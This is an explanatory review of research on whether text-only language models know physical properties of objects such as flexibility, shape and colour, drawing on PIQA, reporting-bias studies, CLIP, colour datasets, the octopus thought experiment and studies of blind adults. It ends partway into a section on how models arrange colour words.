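# Do language models trained only on text know the physical properties of objects, and can retrieved images supply what they lack?

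## What is being asked and how it is tested

Large language models learn to predict words from very large collections of text, and people now ask them many questions about ordinary physical objects. People learn about objects mostly by looking at them and handling them, and they rarely write down what anyone can see, so researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge a model can learn from text alone. Some think text leaves out too much, while others think the way people use words already reflects most of it. Proposals for adding to the text include letting the model look up pictures while it works and training it on images from the start. A few properties may require touch and action to learn.

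PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) is a widely used test of such knowledge. It consists of practical goals, each with two proposed solutions, one right and one wrong. In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) give three example items whose answers depend on flexibility, curvature and porosity.

In one question, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the two options are to blow into a trash bag or a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. Choosing correctly requires knowing that a trash bag is flexible enough to inflate, tie shut and cushion a head. A tin can also holds air, but it is rigid and has no neck to tie.

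Another item asks how to make a hard-shelled taco, and its two solutions differ only in whether the beef, cheese and lettuce go "into" or "onto" the shell. "Into" is correct because the shell is U-shaped. A model that treated the shell as a flat disc would have no reason to prefer "into", since "onto" is right for a flat tostada.

The remaining item is about finding something lost on a carpet. The choice is between covering the end of the vacuum cleaner with a hair net and covering it with a solid seal before turning it on. The cover must let air through but stop the lost object, so the model needs to know that a net is porous and that its holes are smaller than, say, an earring. A solid seal also blocks the air, so the vacuum picks up nothing.

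People got about 95% of PIQA right, against 77% for the best of the three models that Bisk and colleagues tried.

Text-only pretraining means training a model to predict words in a large body of text, with no images, sound or action. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the tokens so far to estimate the probability of every possible next token. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (its trainable numbers) to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. In symbols, training increases the sum of log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over every position i in the text. Some older models,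 such as BERT, instead predict blanked-out words from the words on both sides. Either way, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Because the model learns only from text, it can learn how bags differ from cans only if the text states or implies the difference.

A standard reason to doubt that language models can learn the physical properties of objects from text alone is reporting bias. Writers tend to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual, so word frequencies misrepresent the world. Bisk and colleagues give the example that it is a bad idea to apply eyeshadow with a toothpick, which is obvious but hardly ever appears in print. Text can also mislead a model. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Visually-Augmented Language Modeling*, warn that a model may call the sky red merely because "color" and "red" often occur together in its training text. Reporting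 bias does not prove that models lack the knowledge, though, because text can imply a property without stating it. People rarely write that trash bags are flexible, but they do write about stuffing one into a pocket, which they don't write about tin cans.

### Seeing, using and feeling

A perceptual property is one that people learn by seeing or handling an object. Any decent photograph shows colour, material and shape, such as the curve of the taco shell. Flexibility and porousness show mainly in motion or in use, when someone squeezes the bag or pours water through the net. People feel weight, hardness and temperature, and a photograph of a closed suitcase looks the same whether the suitcase is full or empty.

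Sorting properties by how people ordinarily find them out gives only a rough expectation of where pictures should help, because the groups overlap. A still picture of a crumpled bag is good evidence that the bag bends, and a picture of a hair net shows the mesh, though not the air passing through it. Material is also a clue to properties that can't be seen, so someone who recognises steel can guess that the object is hard and heavy for its size.

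Size is visible, but a picture of a single object doesn't determine it, because a toy car near the camera can fill as much of the frame as a real car further away. Wang and colleagues test colour, shape and relative size ("Is a sofa larger than a cat?"), all at the visible end of the range. The PIQA items go beyond these properties, and the pillow item, for example, depends on flexibility and on softness, which people feel by touch.

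### What "grounded" can mean

Much of the argument about these models is over whether they are "grounded", meaning connected to the things words stand for. The word has at least three senses here, and evidence that a model is grounded in one sense is often weak evidence that it is grounded in another.

In the least demanding sense, a model is grounded if it gives right answers about the world, such as "trash bag", "into" or "hair net". PIQA and the colour tests measure grounding in this sense.

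In another sense, a model knows physical properties if its internal structure mirrors perception. For example, its vectors for colour words might lie in roughly the arrangement that people produce when they compare colours by eye, with orange between red and yellow. A model with this structure might still answer badly if the structure doesn't affect its output, and a model without it might answer well from memorised sentences.

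The most demanding sense requires a causal link to the things named. In this sense, a model's word "coconut" is about coconuts only if real coconuts played the right sort of role in how the model came to use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding in the literature and call this one referential grounding. They argue that it is the one at stake when people ask whether a model's words mean anything apart from what readers make of them. Two of the others concern internal structure. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to sensory representations in the same system, and relational grounding ties words to other words. The last two, which concern linking words to a store of facts and speakers reaching a shared understanding, matter less for physical properties.

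Two thought experiments show how the senses differ. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether a system could learn Chinese from only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Thirty years later Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies in their place. They expected the octopus to fail if a castaway asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut. Their prediction is about whether the answers are right, and PIQA tests something very close to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the plausible replies that language models give to such questions already count against the prediction. They therefore suppose an octopus that never makes a mistake, and ask whether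 its replies would have meaning of their own.

They conclude that some text-only models could have the causal link, and that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it. They argue that tying a word to an image vector connects one representation to another and leaves open how either is connected to the world. A text-only model may get the link in another way, for instance through further training on human feedback. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) connects the causal sense to the structural one. It argues that people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in the relations between words, and that training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. No score on PIQA could settle these disputes. If retrieved pictures raise the number of right answers, that is worth knowing, but it is not yet evidence of a causal link in this philosophical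 sense.

### Scoring a model on a multiple-choice test

A model that only predicts words can still take a multiple-choice test. In likelihood scoring the tester never asks the model to answer. The tester feeds in each candidate answer as a piece of text, reads off how probable the model finds it, and counts the most probable wording as the model's choice. Wang and colleagues score PIQA like this. They join the goal to each of its two solutions and compute the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P over the tokens:

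score = −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A lower score means more probable text, so the solution with the lower score wins.

In an invented example, the goal is to strain pasta without a colander, and the two solutions are "pour it through a T-shirt" and "pour it through a saucepan". Each word counts as one token and, for simplicity, the score is averaged over the solution only. The first four words are the same in both solutions, so they get the same probabilities, say 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose the model then gives "T-shirt" a probability of 0.02 and "saucepan" 0.005. With natural logarithms, the scores are 1.59 for the T-shirt and 1.86 for the saucepan, so the model correctly chooses the T-shirt, which has the lower score.

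Suppose another model was trained on many recipes, where pasta and saucepans often appear together, and gives "saucepan" a probability of 0.05. Its score for the wrong solution drops to 1.40, so the method selects the saucepan. This doesn't show whether the model has learned that saucepans have no holes, because the score measures how likely a wording is, which depends on more than knowledge of the world. The score also includes the words after the point where the two solutions differ. In the pillow item, both solutions continue with "tie with rubber band", and a model that knows something about tin cans should give that phrase a lower probability after "tin can".

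The colour tests use a simpler version of the same method. The tester supplies an unfinished sentence such as "The usual color of [object] is" and compares the probabilities of eleven colours as the next word: red, white, orange, green, blue, yellow, purple, black, pink, grey and brown. Small changes in wording can shift the result, so Wang and colleagues average the accuracy over several phrasings.

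Whether a score is good depends on the number of options. Blind guessing gets 50% with two options and 1/11, or about 9%, with eleven. Wang and colleagues trained a small text-only model for comparison, and it scored 44% on one colour list, which has eleven options, and 47% on the size questions, which have two. The colour score is nearly five times chance, while the size score is slightly below chance. A model can also beat 1/11 without knowing anything about particular objects if some colours are more common in the list than others. If a quarter of the objects were green, a model that always answered "green" would get 25%. The colour list on which the model scored 44% has only 109 objects, so the standard error of a score near 44% is about five percentage points, and a gap of a few points between two models on that list means little.

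Whether the model has been trained on the task also matters. In zero-shot use, the model has had no training on examples of the task, and the prompt contains none. Wang and colleagues run all their tests this way. Task-specific tuning means further training on examples of the task the model will be tested on. Bisk and colleagues tuned their models on more than 16,000 PIQA questions. For each question, they ran the goal through the model once with each solution, and a small added layer converted the model's vector for a special summary token into a single number. Training adjusted the model and the new layer until the right solution tended to get the higher number.

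A tuned score reflects what the model learned in pretraining plus whatever it picked up from 16,000 worked examples, including quirks in how the question writers phrase wrong answers. The PIQA team filtered its questions to remove such quirks, but could remove only those the filter detected. A zero-shot score is closer to a measure of pretraining alone, though it probably understates what the model learned, since likelihood scoring can miss information the model has. The two kinds of score do not belong in one ranking. Bisk and colleagues wrote that matching human scores by heavy tuning on similar data would be "very much *not the point*".

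### How CLIP puts texts and pictures in one space

A system that retrieves images for a piece of text needs a way to select the images that fit. The two common tools are search engines and CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text.

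CLIP is a pair of neural networks, called encoders. One takes in a picture and the other a text, and each puts out a vector of the same length, so a picture and a sentence become two points in the same space. The measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a two-dimensional example, a caption at (0.6, 0.8) has similarity 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with a picture at (0.8, 0.6) and similarity 0 with a picture at (−0.8, 0.6). CLIP vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

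Training teaches the model to match pictures with their captions. Each step uses a batch of N = 32,768 true pairs, which gives N² possible pairings of a picture with a text, of which N are right and more than a billion are wrong. For each picture, the procedure multiplies its similarities to all N texts by a learned scale factor, turns the results into probabilities, and penalises the model when the true caption's probability is low. It does the same for each text over all N pictures and averages the two penalties. Over many batches, this raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of wrong ones.

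Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each picture's caption. They dropped this approach because the model learned far more slowly than one trained only to predict which caption belongs to which picture.

After training, the same similarity is used for labelling and for search. A photograph is labelled by comparing its vector with those of candidate descriptions and choosing the closest. CLIP matched a standard image classifier this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures that classifier was trained on. A search starts from a text and returns the pictures whose vectors are closest to the text's. Wang and colleagues run this search for every word their model reads, over a store of 200 million pictures.

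CLIP learns to keep whatever helps match pictures with their captions, and people who write captions also leave out the obvious. A photograph of a hair net may show every hole, but training does little to make CLIP's image vector record the holes unless some caption depends on them. A language model that receives only the vector, not the photograph, gets only the details the vector preserves.

### Models that train on both

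Few leading models are now text-only. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists images, audio and video alongside web documents and code in the pretraining data, and Google (2026) describes Gemini's training data similarly. If such a model puts the taco filling into the shell, nobody can tell from the answer whether it learned this from recipes, photographs or both. A single score from a single model therefore cannot show what each source of training contributes. One way to measure this is to compare a matched pair, two models alike in text training and size, only one of which also trained on images. Another is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes or replaces one part of a system, for instance by swapping the retrieved pictures for random ones, and measures how far the score falls.

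## The case that text leaves out what everyone can see

People who doubt that text is enough base much of their case on reporting bias, and the evidence for it is older than today's language models. Researchers used to build collections of commonsense knowledge by mining text, and their programs usually assumed that the more often people wrote something, the more likely it was to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used counts from text to check that assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*.

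Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, produced "a person may have eyes" 934,721 times and the matching claim about a spleen 1,568 times, though nearly everyone has both. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time".

Their crash figures better show how large the distortion can get. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. These ratios are rough because the text covers more than one year and one country, but no sensible correction would close the gap.

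Gordon and Van Durme attribute the gaps partly to people's interest in unusual news and partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. So a writer mentions that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow. They also suspect that some knowledge never gets written down because children learn it by handling things before they can talk. Their examples include knowing that solid objects keep their shape and that you can't grab something out of reach.

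They still thought text could reveal some of what people leave unsaid. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. At worst, reporting bias might put an upper limit on how much human knowledge anyone can extract from text.

A neural language model can combine hints from many sentences, so it might avoid a problem that distorts simple counts. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, reran the earlier tests on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all text-only models from 2018 and 2019. They compared how often people do various things in a lifetime with how probable each model found the matching verb after phrases like "The person is". They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The raw phrase counts scored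 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so all three models were further from reality than the counts. The models gave rare events such as dying even more probability than their share of the text. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimates dying because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people.

The models did better in some cases. Their estimates for blinking and eating were more accurate than the counts, and some of them completed "The man turned on the faucet" with running water, though one version of GPT-2 completed it with sprayed blood. The frequency test also may not measure knowledge. A model could know that everyone breathes and still give "breathing" a low probability after "The person is", because people seldom write it.

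### PIQA's questions and its first results

Bisk and colleagues ran into reporting bias when they began collecting PIQA. They first asked people to name a task and a tool for it, and people kept naming forks, knives, hammers and drills. So they instead showed each writer a page from instructables.com, a site where people post home-made projects, and asked for questions inspired by it.

The writer supplied a goal, a correct solution and a "trick", a wrong solution that sounds reasonable. One goal was to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The correct solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release, which sucks the yolk up. The trick is to keep pushing instead of releasing. Other workers then checked the questions, and the team dropped those that people disagreed on, which also removed many that needed specialist knowledge. In about 60% of the remaining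 pairs, the two solutions differ by only one or two words, so checking which solution is on topic gives a model little help.

The team then removed easy items with an algorithm called AFLite. They tuned BERT on 5,000 of the questions and used it to turn the others into vectors. They trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of those vectors and discarded the questions whose answers the classifiers could predict reliably. This was meant to remove questions whose wording gave away the answer, but the method couldn't separate those from questions that BERT could answer from real physical knowledge. If BERT's vectors encoded the fact that a tin can doesn't inflate, a question about that would probably have been removed too. The remaining questions therefore tend to be ones BERT found hard, and the gap between models and people on PIQA probably overstates the gap on everyday questions.

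These were the first results, all after task-specific tuning:

| | Parameters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 124 million | 69.2% |
| BERT | 340 million | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 77.1% |
| People | | 94.9% |

BERT scored lowest even though it beat GPT on most other benchmarks of the time, as one would expect when the filter was built on BERT. The human figure is a majority vote among workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task, so it describes a selected panel rather than a typical person. It was measured on the validation questions, where RoBERTa scored 79.2%, about 16 points lower.

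Bisk and colleagues analyzed RoBERTa's errors using pairs of solutions that differ by a single word. When the word was "spoon", RoBERTa chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". It was close to chance on "before", "after", "top" and "bottom". The researchers think "spoon" is easy because a spoon has few uses and the usual wrong substitutes are sharp or pronged, like a fork or a toothpick. Water has many properties, and the wrong solutions replace it with a variety of things, including milk and alcohol. RoBERTa had seen around 300 training questions whose solutions differed by the word "water", but it still did worse on such questions than on the average question.

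Reporting bias doesn't seem to explain all of this, since writers don't leave common words like "before" and "top" out of instructions. In one item that RoBERTa got wrong, the goal is to remove strawberry stems with a straw, and the solutions differ only in whether the straw goes in from the top or the bottom. Choosing correctly takes some reasoning about where the stem is and which way the straw pushes it, so a model might know the shape of a strawberry and still fail. RoBERTa also did badly on unusual combinations, such as using slices of glue stick as feet for a coaster. The examples it got right had typical answers that may have appeared in its training text.

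PIQA's first round also included no model trained on images for comparison. The errors could have arisen because text lacked the physical knowledge or because a fairly small model was bad at using what text had taught it. Later text-only models passed RoBERTa's score, which favours the second explanation for at least some of the errors.

### The colours of 521 objects

Colour allows a more direct test, because researchers can ask people what colour things are and count what writers say about them. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) did both. For its dataset, CoDa, workers rated how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven basic colours, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team converted the ratings into a probability distribution for each object. Every batch included spinach as a control, and the team rejected any batch in which the worker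 didn't rate spinach more than half green.

They sorted the 521 objects by the shape of these distributions. One typical colour dominates for 198 of them (a lemon is 73% yellow), 208 have a few typical colours (wine is mostly red, white, pink or purple), and 115, such as shirts and cars, can be almost any colour. Reporting bias should affect the single-colour objects most, because people have little reason to write that a carrot is orange.

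For the text side, they counted how often each colour word comes directly before each object's name in Google Books and Wikipedia. The text's estimate for a colour c and an object o is

P(c | o) = count(c, o) / Σ count(c′, o)

where the sum runs over all eleven colours. In Google Books, "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana". If those were the only two colours, the formula would make bananas about 81% green.

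In Google Books, a colour word comes before the name of a single-colour object in 5.6% of mentions on average, compared with 9.7% for objects with a few colours and 20.3% for objects that can be any colour. This is probably the cleanest evidence that people leave out colours they expect the reader to know.

Paik and colleagues then had fourteen text-only models, versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, fill in sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". They tried several wordings and kept each model's best result for every object, which favours the models. They scored agreement by rank correlation, where 100 means two sources put the eleven colours in the same order and 0 means no relation. The models' predictions scored about 63 against the text counts but only 40 to 43 against people's judgements. On single-colour objects, the best model from each family named the top colour 34% to 43% of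 the time, while taking the most frequent colour word in Google Books was right 44% of the time.

So these models matched the text more closely than they matched people, which is good evidence that they had inherited its bias. There is less evidence for the more specific prediction that the bias affects single-colour objects most. The models' agreement with people was 40.1 for single-colour objects and 42.9 for any-colour objects, a difference of about one standard error. Contrary to this prediction, the amplification of the text's bias, averaged over all the models, was slightly larger for objects with a few colours (6.3%) than for objects with one (5.2%).

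The text counts are also limited because they catch only colour words right next to the noun. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that a longer passage may give the typical colour in another way, or that a word like "most" may mark which colours are normal. A sentence such as "bananas turn yellow as they ripen" adds nothing to the count for "yellow banana", but a language model can learn from it.

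Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias "inherently limits" text-only training. They reasoned that the bias is part of how people communicate, and that nobody could remove it from the enormous amount of text a model needs. This assumes that a model trained on biased text must end up with the same bias, but a good enough learner might work out that writers mention a colour when it is unusual, and correct for it. The models in the study had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so the results can't rule that out. Liu and colleagues found that much larger text-only models name typical colours far more accurately.

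CoDa also offers some evidence that images help. It trained a small network to predict objects' colour distributions from each model's vectors, then tested it on objects it hadn't seen. With the full training set of 311 objects, predictions from CLIP's vectors had a correlation of 63.9 with people's judgements, against 54.9 for RoBERTa and 54.0 for GPT-2. But CLIP also differs from the other two in its training text and method, so the nine-point lead can't all be credited to images.

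### The octopus and its critics

The evidence so far is about what particular models got wrong. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the stronger claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. Their argument depends on how they define meaning. They call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, "form". Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents, the things people want to get across, which are usually about something outside language. Understanding is recovering the intent from the form. A system trained only on text has seen only forms, so it has nothing from which to learn how they relate to intents.

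In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways and replies in place of one of them. When the other sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass with "Cool idea, great job!" because it has seen similar replies to similar messages. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, stock replies no longer work. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

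In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a system trains on English text and, separately, on a pile of photos, with nothing linking the two. Then somebody shows it a photo and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They admit that the test is unfair, but say that this is their point, because the training data lack what the system would need to pass it. They are right unless the structure of the text would let the system match words to photos on its own. Whether it would is an empirical question.

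They also cite evidence that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. These findings show how children learn, but not that machines must learn the same way.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. "Justice" means something although nobody can point at it, and so does "aphid-sized accordion", although none exist. Even for an ordinary object like a postage stamp, they argue, physical features aren't essential. People could use stamps made of glass, or stamps that exist only online, and still recognise them as stamps, because what matters is how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its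 relations to other concepts, and text contains many clues to those relations. The view allows that reference matters for some words, but doesn't treat it as necessary for meaning.

This is a good reply to the claim that text-only models have no meanings at all, but it is much less convincing about physical properties. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks some parts of a concept, "like physical appearance". A trash bag's flexibility and a banana's colour are much closer to appearance than to a stamp's role in the postal system.

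Another reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that language models may inherit reference from the community that wrote their training text. In much the same way, people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community that uses the name. But inheriting reference would only make a model's word "banana" refer to bananas, without giving the model the information that they are yellow.

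*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) gives the most helpful reply here. The octopus could consider all the theories of the world above the sea and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. If the castaways stuff bags into their pockets but never cans, a simple theory will treat bags as flexible. The octopus can't run experiments to check, which may slow it down, but Kepler also worked largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had collected.

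A theory that swapped red and green everywhere would fit all the messages as well as the correct one. An octopus that held this theory would answer every question in words correctly, but would get the color wrong the first time it saw a tomato. PIQA and CoDa ask their questions in words, so even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, a text-only model needn't fail either test.

Researchers have not settled the argument. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

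### Levels of experience

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) describe five "World Scopes", each of which gives a learner more to learn from: a curated collection of text, the whole written internet, perception, physical action, and social life. They place most language research of the time at the internet level. They also connect reporting bias to perception, because people's assumption that everybody sees and hears the same things shapes what they leave unwritten.

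One of their questions, whether an orange is more like a baseball or more like a banana, shows what each level is supposed to add. A model trained on a small text collection knows little more than that all three are nouns for things people hold. A model trained on the internet may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. A model that can see may notice that an orange is easier to squash than a baseball, but is likely to misjudge how much force it takes. A learner that has handled all three knows that an orange and a baseball have a similar weight and texture, and that an orange and a banana both have peel, can be squashed and are good to eat. They also expect a model that has watched endless video to judge well whether a car will fit through a tunnel, but not whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown one.

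They thought larger text-only models were running into diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of one another, below 68%. A model with 175 billion parameters scored only eight points higher. Liu and colleagues, however, saw steady gains with size, at least for typical colours.

Piantadosi and Hill agree that perception and action may lead to the richest understanding, but they see no threshold that a learner must cross to have a concept. People meant something by "water" before anyone knew it was H₂O, and chemistry then enriched the concept. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a text-only model has part of the concept of an orange, and each further sense adds to it. Researchers would then need to measure how much text conveys about each property, such as colour or weight, and text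 could convey something even about properties that people learn mainly by touch.

### Could any score count against this view?

It was reasonable for the PIQA team to count the failures of models tuned on 16,000 examples as evidence, while remarking that matching people by heavy tuning would miss the point. If a model fails even with that much help, it probably lacks something, whereas if it succeeds, the help may be the reason. A text-only model could still prove the team wrong by matching people zero-shot on new questions.

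They also say that, philosophically, knowledge "should be learned from interaction with the world". This is a view about how to build AI, so benchmark scores could not refute it.

The World Scopes have a more serious problem. Under the rule in *Experience Grounds Language*, a learner doesn't count as having reached the level of perception if it can succeed at its task without perceiving anything. This is a sensible guard against tests that include unnecessary pictures. But if the rule is used to judge whether text is enough, a text-only model's success can never be evidence that it is, because any task the model solves is then counted as not needing perception.

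The solution is to name the hard questions in advance, as with the frisbee question. That question and the discussion of why it is hard have been on the internet since 2020, so a right answer from a newer model is now weak evidence. A fair test needs new questions of the same kind, written after the model's training data ends, with the prediction of failure recorded before anyone runs the model. Bender and Koller's prediction is harder to test. They say a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", so if a model passes, a defender of the prediction can always reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough.

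CoDa is the easiest of these to check. The human answers existed before anyone tested the models, the scoring is fixed, and if text-only training is inherently limited, text-only models should keep making colour errors however large they get.

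## The case that language already carries perceptual knowledge

Researchers who think text conveys most perceptual properties accept that writers leave out the obvious ones. They argue that a reader can still infer many of these, because how a thing looks and feels affects what people do with it, and people write a great deal about what they do.

Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013), in *Distributional Learning of Appearance*, proposed the "Appearance Hypothesis" that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts. For instance, ropes, belts and snakes are all long, thin and flexible, and writers describe all three as coiling, dangling and wrapping around things. The vectors for these words should therefore share something that corresponds to their shape, even if no writer mentions the shape.

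Readers can also infer some of a thing's properties from its kind. Someone who reads that grebes nest among reeds and lay eggs will guess that a grebe is a bird and therefore has feathers, wings and a beak. One sentence about birds having feathers then covers thousands of species. This works for properties that all members of a kind share, but the reader still doesn't know what colour a grebe is.

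### What blind adults know about how animals look

People blind from birth know a lot about how things look, including things few of them can have touched, such as a rhinoceros. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

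The researchers calculated how often people in each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's figures with the sighted group's. They also asked the sighted people to describe their piles and scored how easily they did so, using an index that rises when people use few words and agree on them.

| | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
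| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colour. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour, because it is the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and from things like where it lives.

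The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Most land mammals have fur, and half of the blind participants thought hippos do, while 45% thought rhinos do. Asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, 70% of sighted people chose the wolf, presumably because gorillas and bears are both bulky, but 63% of blind people chose the gorilla, the only primate. More blind than sighted people also said, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

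The blind participants may have done well on shape partly because they could draw on touch, an explanation that goes back to the philosopher John Locke and that Kim and colleagues couldn't fully rule out. A blind person has felt round things, so "round" connects to a memory of touch, whereas "white" connects only to other words. A text-only model has no such memories for shape or texture, so if Locke was right, it shouldn't be expected to match the blind participants on shape.

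The study supports grounding in the sense of giving correct answers, judged against those of sighted people. It shows that people can give many of these answers without vision, though with help from their other senses.

### How much of this is in word statistics

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that Kim and colleagues had rejected language as the source too quickly. They used word vectors from simple algorithms that learn by predicting which words surround other words and have no separate step for making inferences. They compared how close the vectors for pairs of animals were with how people had sorted the animals.

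The distances between word vectors correlated significantly with people's judgements of shape, texture and colour, although much less for colour than for shape. Lewis and colleagues also tested specific properties, for example by checking whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The right covering for an animal was the closer one more often than chance. The vectors also partly reproduced the family tree of animals, so a learner could get the kinds of animals from text.

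Lewis and colleagues ran a similar comparison for words about light, such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle". An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.90 between blind and sighted people's judgements of these words' meanings. The vectors correlated 0.63 with the blind people's judgements and 0.59 with the sighted people's. Those correlations are high for an algorithm that only predicts neighbouring words, but well below the one between blind and sighted people.

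Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that they had never meant to reject language as a source of knowledge about appearance. They think it mainly teaches people what kinds of animals there are and what each kind is like. They pointed out that, on every dimension, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the word vectors. The vectors matched people on shape but not on texture, and they led to errors that no person made, such as classing goldfish as feathered.

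In another reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful ...*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) questioned whether people mention the colours that are easy to describe. They searched a 750-million-word collection of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often wasn't the typical one. For example, "white elephant" was more common than "gray elephant". Only a quarter of all mentions gave the typical colour. So blind people may do badly on colour because they learn from descriptions that mislead them. This is the reporting bias that Paik and colleagues found in books.

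Ostarek and colleagues also objected that inference from kind can't be an alternative to learning from language, because people probably learn the kinds through language. That seems right. The disagreement was about whether people pick up information about appearance directly from which words occur together or work it out from what they know about kinds. Nobody in this exchange denied that language carries this information.

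A model trained only on text may have perceptual knowledge even if its algorithm makes no explicit inferences. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (2024) notes that word vectors can still contain the results of inferences made by the people who wrote the text.

Text statistics also contain some associations with colour. Many people blind from birth think of red as hot and blue as cold, as sighted people do. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found these associations in word vectors by projection, which roughly means drawing a line between the vectors of two opposite adjectives, such as "cold" and "hot", and seeing where each colour word falls along it.

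More recent work suggests that people also reason from what an object is for. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours man-made objects were likely to have. The objects were 30 pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups gave more colours to objects whose purpose makes colours useful. Individual people's estimates correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at an average of 0.59 for blind people and 0.72 for other sighted people.

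Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that takes only text. On average, its estimates correlated 0.5 with blind people's and 0.5 with sighted people's. For differences within pairs alone, the correlation was 0.6 with the blind group but 0.23 with the sighted group, which was too weak to distinguish from zero. With 30 pairs, this is only weak evidence that GPT-4 works out colourfulness more as blind people do.

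They describe this GPT-4 as trained only on text, but that is doubtful. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that also accepts images, and *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) treats it as a language-vision model. The word vectors are clearer evidence of what a model can learn from text alone, although they match human judgments less well.

### How models arrange colour words

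The evidence so far is mostly about models' answers. Testing for grounding in the structural sense means checking whether a model's vectors for perceptual words have the same arrangement as the perceptions. Colour is a convenient test because researchers have good measurements of how people see it. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used CIELAB, a coordinate system where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

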